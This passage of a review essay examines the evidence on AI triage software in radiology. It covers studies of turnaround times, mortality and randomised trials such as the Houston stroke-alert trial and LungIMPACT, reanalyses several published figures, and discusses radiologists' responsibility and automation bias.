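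A Swiss university hospital also chose a pop-up without reordering when it installed Aidoc's software in November 2019. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, measured the time from the CT scan to several later steps in the patient's care. Radiologists told the emergency department about a bleed after an average of 70 minutes before installation and 63 minutes after it, but the confidence intervals (54 to 85 and 55 to 71 minutes) overlap almost entirely. The time until emergency doctors asked another specialty for a consultation fell from 166 to 163 minutes, so the difference had shrunk from 7 minutes to 3 by that step.

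Patients without a bleed seemed to benefit more. Their turnaround time in the emergency department fell from 205 to 167 minutes during working hours. A pop-up about bleeding is unlikely to have caused this, although a radiologist might clear a patient more confidently when no pop-up appears. The pandemic began a few months after installation and may have changed the workload. The study includes 1,433 patients from the year before installation and 3,017 from the year after, so the two groups may not be comparable.

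The clearest null result comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, collected 9,954 head CTs during 2021. The software was an Aidoc product, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Radiologists worked without it in May and June, and with a pop-up for flagged scans from the end of September to early December. Average turnaround for scans showing a bleed was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it (p = 0.11).

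The study included about 74 scans a day in the first phase and 95 in the second. If these numbers reflect the hospital's workload, the radiologists had 27% more head CTs to read when they used the software, and the longer queue could have hidden a time saving. The result is still evidence against the pop-up, especially since O'Neill and colleagues also found no effect from one.

At Eunpyeong St. Mary's Hospital in Seoul, the number of scans fell instead. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) compares 541 head CTs from the 35 days before installation with 415 from a similar period after it. The software displayed a probability of bleeding beside each scan in the worklist, and two radiologists decided what to read first. Unlike American triage software, it also showed them where in the image the bleed might be. The average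 time from completed scan to final report fell from 1,452 to 870 minutes for scans with a bleed. It also fell for scans without one, so the lighter workload probably explains much of the gain.

The researchers based their main analysis on each day's reading order. The median position of scans with a bleed moved from about seventh to between first and second. The correlation between order of arrival and order of reading fell from 0.61 to 0.01, where 1 would mean the radiologists read every scan in the order it arrived. This is good evidence that the radiologists used the scores, but it doesn't show how many minutes patients gained.

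### Deaths and disability after a brain haemorrhage

*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) measured deaths as well as reading times. It compared emergency patients with brain haemorrhage at Sheba Medical Center in Israel from 2017, before the hospital installed Aidoc's software, with those from 2019, after installation. Mortality within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. Average disability at discharge fell from 3.17 to 2.84 on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

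Much of the ten-percentage-point fall in mortality comes from how the researchers counted. When they calculated 30-day mortality, they removed every patient who died after day 30, although those patients should have counted as survivors. Removing them raises the death rate, especially for 2017, because the study followed the 2017 patients for longer and so recorded more late deaths.

| | 2017 | 2019 |
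|---|---|---|
| Patients with brain haemorrhage | 289 | 298 |
| Died within 30 days | 63 | 48 |
| Removed from the calculation | 61 | 23 |
| Published 30-day mortality | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| 30-day mortality among all patients | 21.8% | 16.1% |

Among all patients, the fall is just under six percentage points (p of about 0.08 on a simple test). The same correction at 120 days gives 26.6% and 21.1% (p of about 0.12). A real benefit is still possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears from the published figures.

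It is also unclear how the software would have saved so many lives. CT turnaround time fell by only about an eighth, and the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Kotovich and colleagues suggest that flags may also have helped radiologists notice faint bleeds, or stopped doctors from giving clot-preventing drugs to patients who were bleeding. Both explanations are plausible, but in each the software would have helped by improving diagnosis, not by reordering the worklist.

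The share of patients taking blood thinners or antiplatelet drugs fell from 41.8% to 28.8% between the two years. These drugs can make bleeding worse, so patients in 2019 may have had a better outlook from the start. The published fall in mortality was concentrated among patients who took them, as one would expect if earlier diagnosis let doctors reverse the drugs sooner. But the calculation for this subgroup left out late deaths in the same way.

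To rule out a general improvement in care, the researchers looked at patients with ischaemic stroke or a heart attack, whom the software did not assess. Their mortality did not fall. This is useful evidence against a general improvement, but the comparison could not detect a change in how the hospital treated brain haemorrhage. The number of patients with ischaemic stroke also rose from 608 to 1,126, while the number with a heart attack fell from 217 to 160, so the hospital may have been admitting or recording different patients.

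Seyam and colleagues found no change in mortality at the Swiss hospital, where 16.4% of patients died before installation and 16.8% after. They argue that faster detection alone is unlikely to reduce deaths while doctors lack a specific treatment for brain haemorrhage, though earlier control of blood pressure might reduce disability.

### Clots found by chance and clots doctors suspected

Reported reductions in turnaround time for pulmonary embolism range from none to several days, with the largest for incidental clots in cancer patients. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues cite a study by Topff and colleagues in which the median turnaround for these clots fell from 7,772 to 148 minutes. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, apparently describing the same study, reports a fall from several days to 91 minutes. The 91-minute figure covers only clots that the software correctly flagged, which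 may explain the difference.

Leaving out missed clots lowers the average wait considerably. Mansuri and colleagues found that Aidoc's software for incidental clots detected 73.5% of them in routine use. If those patients waited 91 minutes and the rest still waited 7,772 minutes, the average for all patients with a clot would be about 35 hours. That is still far less than more than five days, but most of the remaining delay would fall on the roughly one quarter of patients whose clots the software missed.

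Savage and colleagues, however, found no significant change in turnaround (p = 0.26) in a 2024 study of incidental clots that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues also cite.

Doctors order a scan of the lung arteries when they already suspect a clot, and they usually want the answer quickly. The table gives average turnaround times in minutes for scans that showed a clot. The figures come from the summary by Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, except for the Chicago results and the details for Batra and colleagues, whose abstract Aidoc republishes on its website.

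| | Before | After | Saving | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | Yes |
| Batra and colleagues | 59.9 | 47.6 | 12.2 | Yes |
| Rothenberg and colleagues | 52.1 | 44.0 | 8.1 | No |
| Chicago, other hours | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | No |
| Schmuelling and colleagues | not given | not given | 7 | No |

These results conflict less than they seem to. All five show shorter waits, and the 8-minute reduction that Rothenberg and colleagues found is close to the 12 minutes that Batra and colleagues found, although only the second is statistically significant. When each study has only a few hundred clots, including a few with very long waits, a ten-minute reduction can easily be statistically significant in one study and not in another.

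Batra and colleagues also measured wait time, which fell by 12.0 minutes, from 33.4 to 21.4, and accounted for almost all of the reduction in turnaround time. Reading and reporting still took about 26 minutes. This is consistent with the software moving scans forward without helping radiologists read them, but a shorter queue for any other reason would produce the same pattern. During regular hours, wait time for scans ordered as routine fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes, although the confidence interval for that reduction runs from 2 to 65 minutes.

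In Chicago, the average wait during working hours fell partly because very long waits became rarer. The slowest 2.5% of reports took more than 425 minutes before installation and more than 199 after it. The median fell from 35.4 to 22.4 minutes, so a typical wait shortened by 13 minutes, less than the 22-minute fall in the average. The post-installation period covered 29 months from around December 2019, so nearly all of it was during the pandemic. But a hospital-wide change that shortened waits would probably have done so on nights and weekends too, and the median for those times rose slightly, from 24.7 to 26.0 minutes.

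### Stroke alerts and the time to treatment

Software for large-vessel occlusion (LVO) alerts the specialist who can remove the clot, so the time until treatment matters more than the time until the report. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a study in which notification came 22 minutes earlier with the software and puncture of the artery 23 minutes earlier. The similar gains suggest that earlier notification led to earlier treatment. At the Swiss hospital, by contrast, most of the small gain in reporting a bleed had disappeared by the time doctors requested a consultation.

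An alert has more chance to help a patient who first goes to a hospital that can't remove clots. The specialist works at another hospital, and an early alert lets the two hospitals arrange the transfer sooner. At a stroke centre, the alert may add nothing because the team may already be looking at the images.

For a transferred patient, door-to-puncture time at the second hospital starts when the ambulance arrives, so it does not show a gain if the alert gets the patient into the ambulance 20 minutes earlier. A study of transferred patients therefore has to start timing at the first hospital. An average that combines transferred patients with direct arrivals is hard to interpret.

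Earlier treatment should also reduce disability, but this is harder to measure. By Saver and colleagues' estimate, treating patients 23 minutes sooner would help about six in every 100. If the share of patients who recover well rose from 40% to 46%, a study would need about 1,060 treated patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A single hospital is unlikely to treat that many in a year, so a study there could easily find faster treatment but no measurable change in disability, even if the benefit were real.

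### Long waits and large savings

The natural explanation for these mixed results is that the software saves a lot of time where scans used to wait for hours, and little where radiologists already opened them within minutes. Most of the evidence fits. The savings at Geisinger and among Ginat's outpatients came from scans that would typically have waited several hours, and the savings for incidental clots came from scans that would have waited days. For suspected clots, the saving was smaller where reports were already faster, falling from 22 minutes where they had taken 69 to 3 minutes where they had taken 45.

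After installation, average turnaround for suspected clots was between 42 and 48 minutes in all four comparisons that include it. Radiologists probably spend much of that time reading the scan and writing the report, which triage software doesn't speed up. But the link between longer earlier times and larger savings is partly arithmetical, because the saving is the earlier time minus the later one. A hospital whose earlier average happened to be unusually high would show a large saving even if the software did nothing. The difference between working hours and other times in Chicago is better evidence because it comes from one hospital with one product.

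Long waits didn't always lead to time savings. Ginat's inpatients waited about five hours, but their median wait barely fell, and reports in Alabama took nearly two and a half hours without getting any faster. Flags save time only if they change what radiologists read next, and they probably did so less when they appeared on 41% of scans or only as a pop-up. In Alabama, most of the average turnaround may also have been time after the radiologist opened the scan, which a flag can't shorten.

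A hospital that wants to predict how much time the software would save should look at how long scans showing the target condition wait before anyone opens them, separately for emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. An average over all scans can hide the long waits of the few outpatients who would benefit most, and a long turnaround time doesn't prove that scans are waiting in a queue.

### How long unflagged scans waited

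FDA researchers wrote in 2025 that they knew of no study that had quantified the delay to patients whose scans move back in the worklist. Several hospitals have published times for unflagged scans, but these figures don't isolate the delay caused by reordering. Ginat and Arbabshirani and colleagues give waits only for the period after installation. Unflagged outpatient scans waited a median of 326 minutes in Ginat's study, but they might have waited just as long without the software.

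In the Seoul study, average turnaround for scans without a bleed fell from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes after installation, a larger drop than for scans with one. Reordering can't have caused this, and the smaller number of scans probably accounts for much of it. The figures may also contain an error, because the two groups' averages imply an overall average of about 2,000 minutes before installation, but the paper gives 1,610.

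The change in reading order gives a rough estimate of the delay for patients without a bleed. On a typical day after installation, the hospital had 12 scans, two of them with a bleed. If both moved forward by about six places, the other ten patients would each have waited for about one extra reading on average, a small delay compared with a turnaround of many hours.

A Singapore study of chest X-rays also reports faster results for everyone. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in arrival order, then read them again at least four weeks later in an order set by software. Average turnaround fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 for normal ones. But in the second session the software also drafted the reports, which cut the median time to report a normal X-ray from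 two minutes to 12 seconds, and faster reading alone would have shortened the queue for every patient.

These times also started when the radiologist began a reading session, not when the patient had the X-ray, so they don't measure how long patients actually waited. The study reports an average of more than 14 hours without the software, which is surprisingly long even when measured from the start of a session. If eight radiologists shared the 1,054 X-rays, each would read about 132. At two minutes per X-ray, that would take less than four and a half hours, and the average X-ray would be finished after little more than two. The reported times must therefore include other work or breaks, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new order.

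Measuring the delay directly is difficult because it is small compared with the ordinary variation in waits. In Ginat's study, the standard deviation for unflagged emergency scans, a measure of how widely the waits varied, was 194 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d minutes in the average, a before-and-after study needs roughly

n = 15.7 × 194² / d²

scans in each period. For the nine-minute delay in the queueing example with one radiologist, this comes to about 7,300 scans, which a large hospital can collect. For a delay of one minute, it comes to about 590,000. A study that finds no change in the average wait of unflagged scans can therefore easily have missed a delay.

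A more practical method would be to count the flagged scans that overtook each unflagged scan and measure how long radiologists spent reading them. This avoids comparing two periods with different workloads, but it requires a record of when radiologists opened and closed each scan.

The same records could show how long patients with missed bleeds waited. At Geisinger the software found 70% of the bleeds, so about 26 scans with bleeding kept their routine label. The accuracy figures in Ginat's study imply that roughly 200 to 250 scans with bleeding went unflagged. Ginat includes their waits only in the average for all unflagged scans, thousands of which showed no bleeding.

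## Randomised trials and controlled reading experiments

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of triage software from the effects of other changes the hospital made in the same months. If a trial switches the software on and off at random, those other changes should affect scans read with and without it about equally. A difference too large to be chance then comes from the software or from something the hospital switched on with it.

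Randomising individual patients doesn't work well, because patients on the same worklist affect each other's waiting times. When the software moves a flagged scan up, a scan in the comparison group may move back, and the difference between the groups then overstates the time saved. Researchers therefore usually randomise days, or the dates on which hospitals switch the software on. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the software, and they switch it on one after another in random order. Researchers can then compare each hospital's times before and after the switch, and use the hospitals that haven't switched yet to check whether times were improving anyway.

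### Stroke alerts at four hospitals in Houston

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) report a stepped-wedge trial of Viz.ai's software for detecting large-vessel occlusion (LVO) at four stroke centres from January 2021 to February 2022. They feared that staff who didn't know whether to expect an alert for a given patient might make dangerous mistakes. They were also reluctant to make hospitals wait long for a product that the FDA had cleared and Medicare paid extra for. The scanners sent images to the software from the start of the trial, but staff received no alerts until their hospital's switch-on date.

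The trial covered 243 patients who came directly to one of the emergency departments and had a clot removed, 140 before the software was switched on and 103 after. The 140 include nine patients treated during two-week transition periods. Median door-to-puncture time fell from 100 to 88 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The time from the start of the CT scan to the start of the procedure fell by 9.8 minutes, so most of the gain came after the scan had started.

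This is the best evidence so far that triage software gets patients treated sooner. The gain is much smaller than the 51 minutes by which Viz.ai's alert came before the radiologist's phone call in the company's 2018 test. Either these hospitals had less delay to remove, or hearing about a blockage much earlier doesn't let a team start treatment much earlier.

The trial's statistical evidence is weaker than the main interval suggests. In a stepped wedge, most patients treated with the software come from the later months, so a general improvement over time can look like an effect of the software. Adjusting for the month left the estimate at 11.3 minutes but widened the interval to between 0.5 and 22.1. Door-to-puncture times showed no clear downward trend before or after the switch-on, which is reassuring. The researchers chose to switch on the academic hospital last because its many trainees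 needed more preparation. They therefore randomised only the order of the other three hospitals, which allowed six possible orders, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

Disability did not clearly improve. At 90 days, 42% of patients seen after the software was switched on could live independently, compared with 32% of those seen before (p = 0.47). A ten-point gap among all 243 patients would give a p-value of about 0.11, so many patients probably had no 90-day assessment. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with considerable harm or a large benefit. By Saver and colleagues' estimate, treating people 11 minutes sooner would help about three in every 100, and a trial would need more than 4,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably.

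Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%). Eleven minutes can hardly explain a drop of 19 percentage points. After the switch-on, fewer patients had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, fewer had a serious bleed after treatment, and the first scans showed slightly less brain damage. The first two differences could easily be due to chance but may have contributed to the fall in deaths. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the explanation isn't clear, and they did not adjust the death rates for these differences.

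The trial left out transferred patients, who may benefit more from an early alert. In Houston, doctors usually decide on treatment before the transfer and take these patients straight to the treatment room.

### The alert and the group messages

On the switch-on date, staff began receiving the alert, brain images on their phones and a secure group chat for each patient, all at the same time, so the 11-minute effect is that of all three combined.

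The alert could have helped by arriving within minutes of the scan, sometimes before the images had reached the hospital's own viewing system. The group chat could have helped because removing a clot takes many people, including the neurologist, the anaesthetist, the porters and the team in the treatment room. They can prepare at the same time if they all learn of the patient together. Staff may also have worked faster because they knew colleagues could now see how quickly they responded. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite another study in which hospitals treated strokes faster once they began sending treatment times to staff pagers.

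The timings don't show which part of the intervention mattered most. Patients received clot-dissolving drugs only 3.5 minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors can often give these drugs without knowing whether a large artery is blocked, so an alert about a blockage should have little effect on when they are given. But the group chat should also have little effect, because most of the people in it aren't involved in giving the drugs. Door-to-puncture time fell more among patients who didn't receive the drugs (14.3 minutes) than among those who did (6.6 minutes), though the intervals overlap widely.

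A trial could separate the effect of the automatic alert from that of the phone images and group chat by giving some hospitals only the images and chat. A doctor or technologist would start the chat by hand. If treatment also came ten minutes sooner at those hospitals, a messaging app could provide most of the benefit without false alarms from the software.

In 2020, Wismüller and Stockmaster ran a small randomised trial of flags for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH). It measured reporting time, so it can't show whether patients with a bleed received treatment sooner.

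### Suspected lung cancer in five English hospital trusts

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of a reordered worklist. It concerned lung cancer, where delays run to weeks, and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomised days at each of five trusts. On some days, Qure.ai's qXR software sent the worklist a notification for every X-ray it judged abnormal, so that staff could report it at once, and on other days it sent none. Reporting staff could see the software's marks on the image on both kinds of day, so the trial separates the effect of prioritisation from any help with reading.

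The table gives medians, while the ratio compares geometric means. A few very long waits affect geometric means less than they affect ordinary averages. A ratio below 1 means the time was shorter with priority.

| Time from chest X-ray | Without priority | With priority | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| To any later CT | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
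| To CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| To CT, if the report led to one | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but patients didn't get a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment measurably sooner, and the stage of the cancer at diagnosis didn't differ. The figure of 53 days to any CT means little, because many of those scans were unrelated to the X-ray. The rows restricted to related scans are more informative and also show no gain.

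Saving thirteen hours on the report could not have made much difference to a diagnostic process that takes six weeks. The researchers designed the trial to detect a diagnosis ten days earlier, so even if every hour saved had carried through to the diagnosis, the effect would have been too small for the trial to detect. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis still allows for a gain or loss of about a week, but it makes the larger benefits that people had hoped for unlikely.

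The London hospital trust UCLH led the trial. The principal investigator, Woznitza, told the trust that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot (UCLH, 2026). The English standard is a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 patients in the trial had a CT that soon, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

An earlier trial at Homerton University Hospital in London supports this explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza and colleagues randomised half-day sessions to immediate reporting or reporting within 24 hours. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT if it looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without. The reports can have come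 only about a day sooner, so most of the 31-day difference probably came from offering the CT while the patient was still in the building. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The software also prioritised many X-rays. Experts reviewed most of the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed. In this group alone, the software had marked an opacity on more than 19,000, about a fifth of all X-rays in the trial. Only 0.6% of X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer, so the software prioritised at least thirty patients without lung cancer for every one who had it.

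Even the 13 hours may overstate how much the software speeds up reporting. X-rays typically waited a day or two for a report, so those from days with and without priority presumably sat in the same list. A flagged X-ray could then overtake one from the day before, which would slow the comparison group. The analysis also treated each X-ray as independent, although X-rays taken on the same day at the same hospital share staff and a backlog, so the interval for reporting time is too narrow.

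Interim results from 68,647 X-rays and 191 cancers, covered in AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, had looked more promising. But the median time to diagnosis was slightly longer with prioritisation, at 33.5 days against 30 without it, and the final results do not support the headline's claim about CT scans.

### Glasgow changed the next step too

Woznitza and colleagues knew of only one other randomised study of prioritised chest X-rays, the RADICAL trial in Glasgow. It used the same software in a stepped-wedge design, with three groups of hospitals switching it on two months apart. University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* gives a total of 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals. The main outcome is the time until someone decides whether a suspicious X-ray needs a follow-up CT, according to the registration in Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection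 and identification of cancer in the lung*.

The researchers don't appear to have published that result, the time to CT or the time to diagnosis. Scotland's health technology advisers, SHTG (2024), expected data after April 2025, but the university's summary lists four of the six planned papers as still being written.

The result, when it comes, will reflect more than the reordered worklist, because the hospitals also changed the next step. Katriona Brooksbank, a regional head of innovation at the health board, described the change at a conference, Futurescot reports. Staff used to write to the family doctor about a suspicious X-ray, and ordering the CT could take a couple of weeks. They began phoning the patient directly, which a hospital could do without any software, and some patients had the CT the same day.

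Staff interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) felt that patients with suspicious X-rays now had a CT within a few days. One of two patients with lung cancer in a focus group described a scan within three or four days and treatment within three weeks. These accounts fit the Homerton result, but we can't tell from them how much the software contributed.

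The software may also have missed many urgent X-rays. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 2,881 X-rays from the Glasgow hospitals, 7.9% of which radiologists had marked as urgently suspicious for cancer. At Qure.ai's recommended thresholds, sensitivity was 43% to 50%, so at least half of the suspicious X-rays would have kept their ordinary place in the list. The true sensitivity may be higher, because the radiologists judged the images without the patient's history, so old scars and known cancers also counted as misses.

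The researchers then combined the software's scores into one weighted score and set the threshold to flag about 15% of X-rays, roughly what the department could handle. This raised sensitivity to around 60% in X-rays they had held back for testing. A radiologist's intuition about which scores to use was unreliable. The tuberculosis score predicted suspicion of cancer better than the mass score, probably because the two diseases look similar on an X-ray.

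### Reading the same scans twice

In a controlled reading experiment, the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, so a change of patients or readers can't explain any difference between the two sets of readings. But no patient is waiting for the result, and the researchers set the length of the queue.

*Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* reports a controlled reading experiment on aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Three radiologists each read 95 CT scans, 35 of which showed a dissection, in random order. At least a month later they read them again, with the scans that Avicenna.AI's software had flagged at the front. Employees of the company co-wrote the study. For the 33 dissections that the software found, the average time until a radiologist had finished the scan fell from 15.8 to 5.1 minutes. Average reading time fell from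 21 to 14 seconds per scan.

Timing for every scan started when the radiologist sat down to read, as if all 95 patients had been scanned at the same time. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the gain came from the new order. The middle row of the table shows the calculated result of moving the 33 flagged scans to the front while keeping the reading speed of the first session.

| Average minutes until the scan was finished | 33 flagged dissections | 62 other scans |
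|---|---|---|
| Random order, first session | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Flagged scans first, at the old speed (calculated) | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| Flagged scans first, second session | 5.1 | 16.5 |

Nearly all of the gain for flagged patients came from reordering the worklist. Reordering alone would have made the other patients wait about five minutes longer, but faster reading more than made up for the delay. Avicenna.AI's software drew a red box around the dissection and named its type, which probably explains some of the faster reading. American triage software isn't allowed to point to a location in the image, so it might not offset the delay as well.

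The order of the sessions may also explain some of the difference. All three radiologists read without the software first, so by the second session they had practised the task and had already seen every scan. A month's break makes it hard to remember individual scans but doesn't remove the effect of practice. Having some of the readers start with the software would have helped balance this out.

The share of dissections, 37%, is also far higher than in any emergency department. If N scans are waiting at once, each takes S minutes and the software flags a share p of them, the average times until a scan is finished are roughly

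flagged: p × N × S / 2

unflagged: (1 + p) × N × S / 2.

In random order, both waits would average N × S / 2. Flagging therefore shortens the wait for flagged scans by a share 1 − p and lengthens it for the others by a share p. About a third of the scans were flagged here, so flagged patients wait 65% less and everyone else waits 35% longer. If the software flagged 5%, flagged patients would wait 95% less and the others 5% longer. The high share of flagged scans therefore makes the software look less useful to flagged patients, and worse for the rest, than it would be on an ordinary list of the same length. However, few hospitals ever have 95 such scans waiting for one radiologist, and flagging saves little time when the queue is short.

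The averages also leave out the two dissections that the software missed, which went to the back of the list with the normal scans. The paper cites an estimate that the risk of death rises by 1% to 2% per hour in the first day, so treating a patient 11 minutes sooner would lower that risk by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the Singapore study of chest X-rays described in the previous section, the median wait before a radiologist opened an X-ray fell from 687 to 42 minutes, and the median time to read and report it fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

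Average turnaround over all X-rays fell from 876 to 82 minutes. Faster reading with the drafted reports accounts for perhaps an hour and a half of that drop, and reordering the worklist accounts for none of it. The rest probably reflects how the sessions were set up. In the first, the radiologists worked through live lists over several months, while in the second they read a saved set and didn't have to wait for X-rays to arrive.

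Comparing patients within the second session gives a better estimate of the effect of reordering. Patients with a critical finding waited about 40 minutes less than the session average, and those with normal X-rays waited about six minutes more. The 40-minute estimate is imprecise because there were only 28 critical X-rays.

The reading times are also less certain. Times for the first session came from the hospital's image archive, apparently in whole minutes, while times for the second came from the software platform, in seconds. The radiologists also had to use the drafting tool. They removed at least one of its suggested findings in 47% of reports, so they were not simply accepting the drafts. Other studies the paper cites found no such gain. In a randomised trial of emergency chest X-rays by Hwang and colleagues, AI help with interpretation did not significantly change efficiency, and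 in a study of prostate MRI by Wenderott and colleagues, scans took longer to process with the software.

### A trial that could detect harm to unflagged patients

None of these trials reports whether reordering harmed the patients whose scans moved back. The Houston software did not reorder the worklist, so the question hardly applies to that trial. In LungIMPACT, the slowest quarter of reports took more than 93 hours on days with prioritisation and more than 99 hours on days without it. These figures show no sign of longer delays, but they combine flagged and unflagged X-rays. In Glasgow, some patients with normal X-rays told Steel and colleagues that they had waited several weeks for their results, though they might have waited as long before the software was introduced.

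In LungIMPACT, the software judged the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer to be normal. These are the patients most at risk from reordering. A radiologist or radiographer saw something abnormal in 22 of them, and their median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days for patients in whom both the software and the reader saw something. This difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't measure the effect of reordering because it combines days with and without prioritisation. Comparing the 55 patients by type of day would measure that effect, but with so few patients the trial could reliably detect only a doubling of the time to diagnosis.

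A longer wait is easier to detect than harm. The previous section estimated that a before-and-after study needs about 7,300 scans in each period to detect a nine-minute delay. A trial that randomises days needs more, because scans from the same day resemble each other. With m scans a day and a correlation r between them, the number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

For 100 scans a day and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6, so the trial would need about 43,000 unflagged scans in each group. LungIMPACT had slightly more X-rays than that in each group, and five hospitals each reading 100 such scans a day could collect enough for both groups in about six months. Randomising days would suit emergency scans, which radiologists usually read within hours. For X-rays that wait for days, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals or longer periods so that flagged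 scans from one group don't overtake scans from the other.

Randomised trials cannot feasibly be large enough to detect the software's effect on deaths. Suppose a hospital's software looks only for other conditions, and a patient with an aortic dissection waits nine minutes longer as a result. If the risk of death rises by 2 percentage points per hour, the delay would add 0.3 percentage points. If 20% of such patients would die even without the delay, a trial would need about 280,000 people with a dissection in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

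## Whether radiologists remain fully responsible

There is a strong case that triage software does not change radiologists' responsibility. The software makes no diagnosis and removes no scans from the worklist. A physician still looks at every image and signs every report, and if the software breaks down, patients get the care they would have had without it. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed makes the same mistake as one working without the software, and answers for it in the same way. Under ContaCT's terms of use, as described in Innolitics' *DEN170073*, the clinicians who receive its messages remain responsible for viewing the full images, evaluating the patient and talking to the treating physician before they make decisions about care.

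The argument that radiologists remain fully responsible combines three claims: a physician reads every scan, reads it as carefully as before, and controls when to read it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a physician can read a scan carefully but an hour too late.

### A physician reads every scan

On paper, radiologists remain fully responsible, because the FDA's definition of the class excludes software that takes scans out of the queue. Researchers are already studying software that would do so. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) examines "rule-out" software, which would pick out very low-risk screening mammograms so that no radiologist has to read them. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reviews a similar idea for chest X-rays.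 Both papers call this triage, which is confusing because the FDA's triage class does not permit it. A hospital that used rule-out software could no longer claim that a physician had read every scan.

With today's products, the greater danger is that doctors act before the radiologist reads the scan. The FDA sent its April 2022 letter about software for large-vessel occlusion because real-world use suggested that some doctors might not know what the software was for. The agency told them never to use it in place of an imaging physician's interpretation. If they relied on it for diagnosis, or for arteries it was not designed to assess, they could miss a blockage or find it late, and the patient could be injured or die. The FDA updated the letter in July 2023 to add the study by Kunst and colleagues, but did not change its recommendations.

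The FDA did not describe any incidents or say how many there were, so its letter is evidence that the agency took misuse seriously, but not of how common misuse was. Vivek Bansal, who leads neuroradiology at the company Radiology Partners, gave a plausible account of how misuse could happen in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*. Neurologists, neurosurgeons and the specialists who remove clots know the brain's vessels well, but they may not study CT images as closely as a radiologist does. Tracing tiny branches from slice to slice is slow, and it is particularly hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room while the patient is losing brain cells.

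When it authorised ContaCT, the FDA assumed that usual care would continue if the software missed a blockage. But a stroke team that has worked with alerts for a year may take the absence of an alert to mean that the patient has no blockage, and turn to other patients. The radiologist still reads the scan and finds the blockage, but the team has lost time it would not have lost before it relied on alerts.

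### What wrong output does to the reading

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of output despite contrary evidence, could make radiologists read images less carefully. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, radiologist Nina Kottler describes it as "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it".

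The largest measured effects come from diagnostic aids, which show radiologists an assessment of the image while they are reading it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 screening mammograms, in which the aid had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. The readers' median sensitivity for the missed cancers was 71% without the aid and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which amounts to about ten of the 14 cancers found without the aid and five or six with it. Readers also looked at these images less often and for less time when the aid had wrongly marked them as clear.

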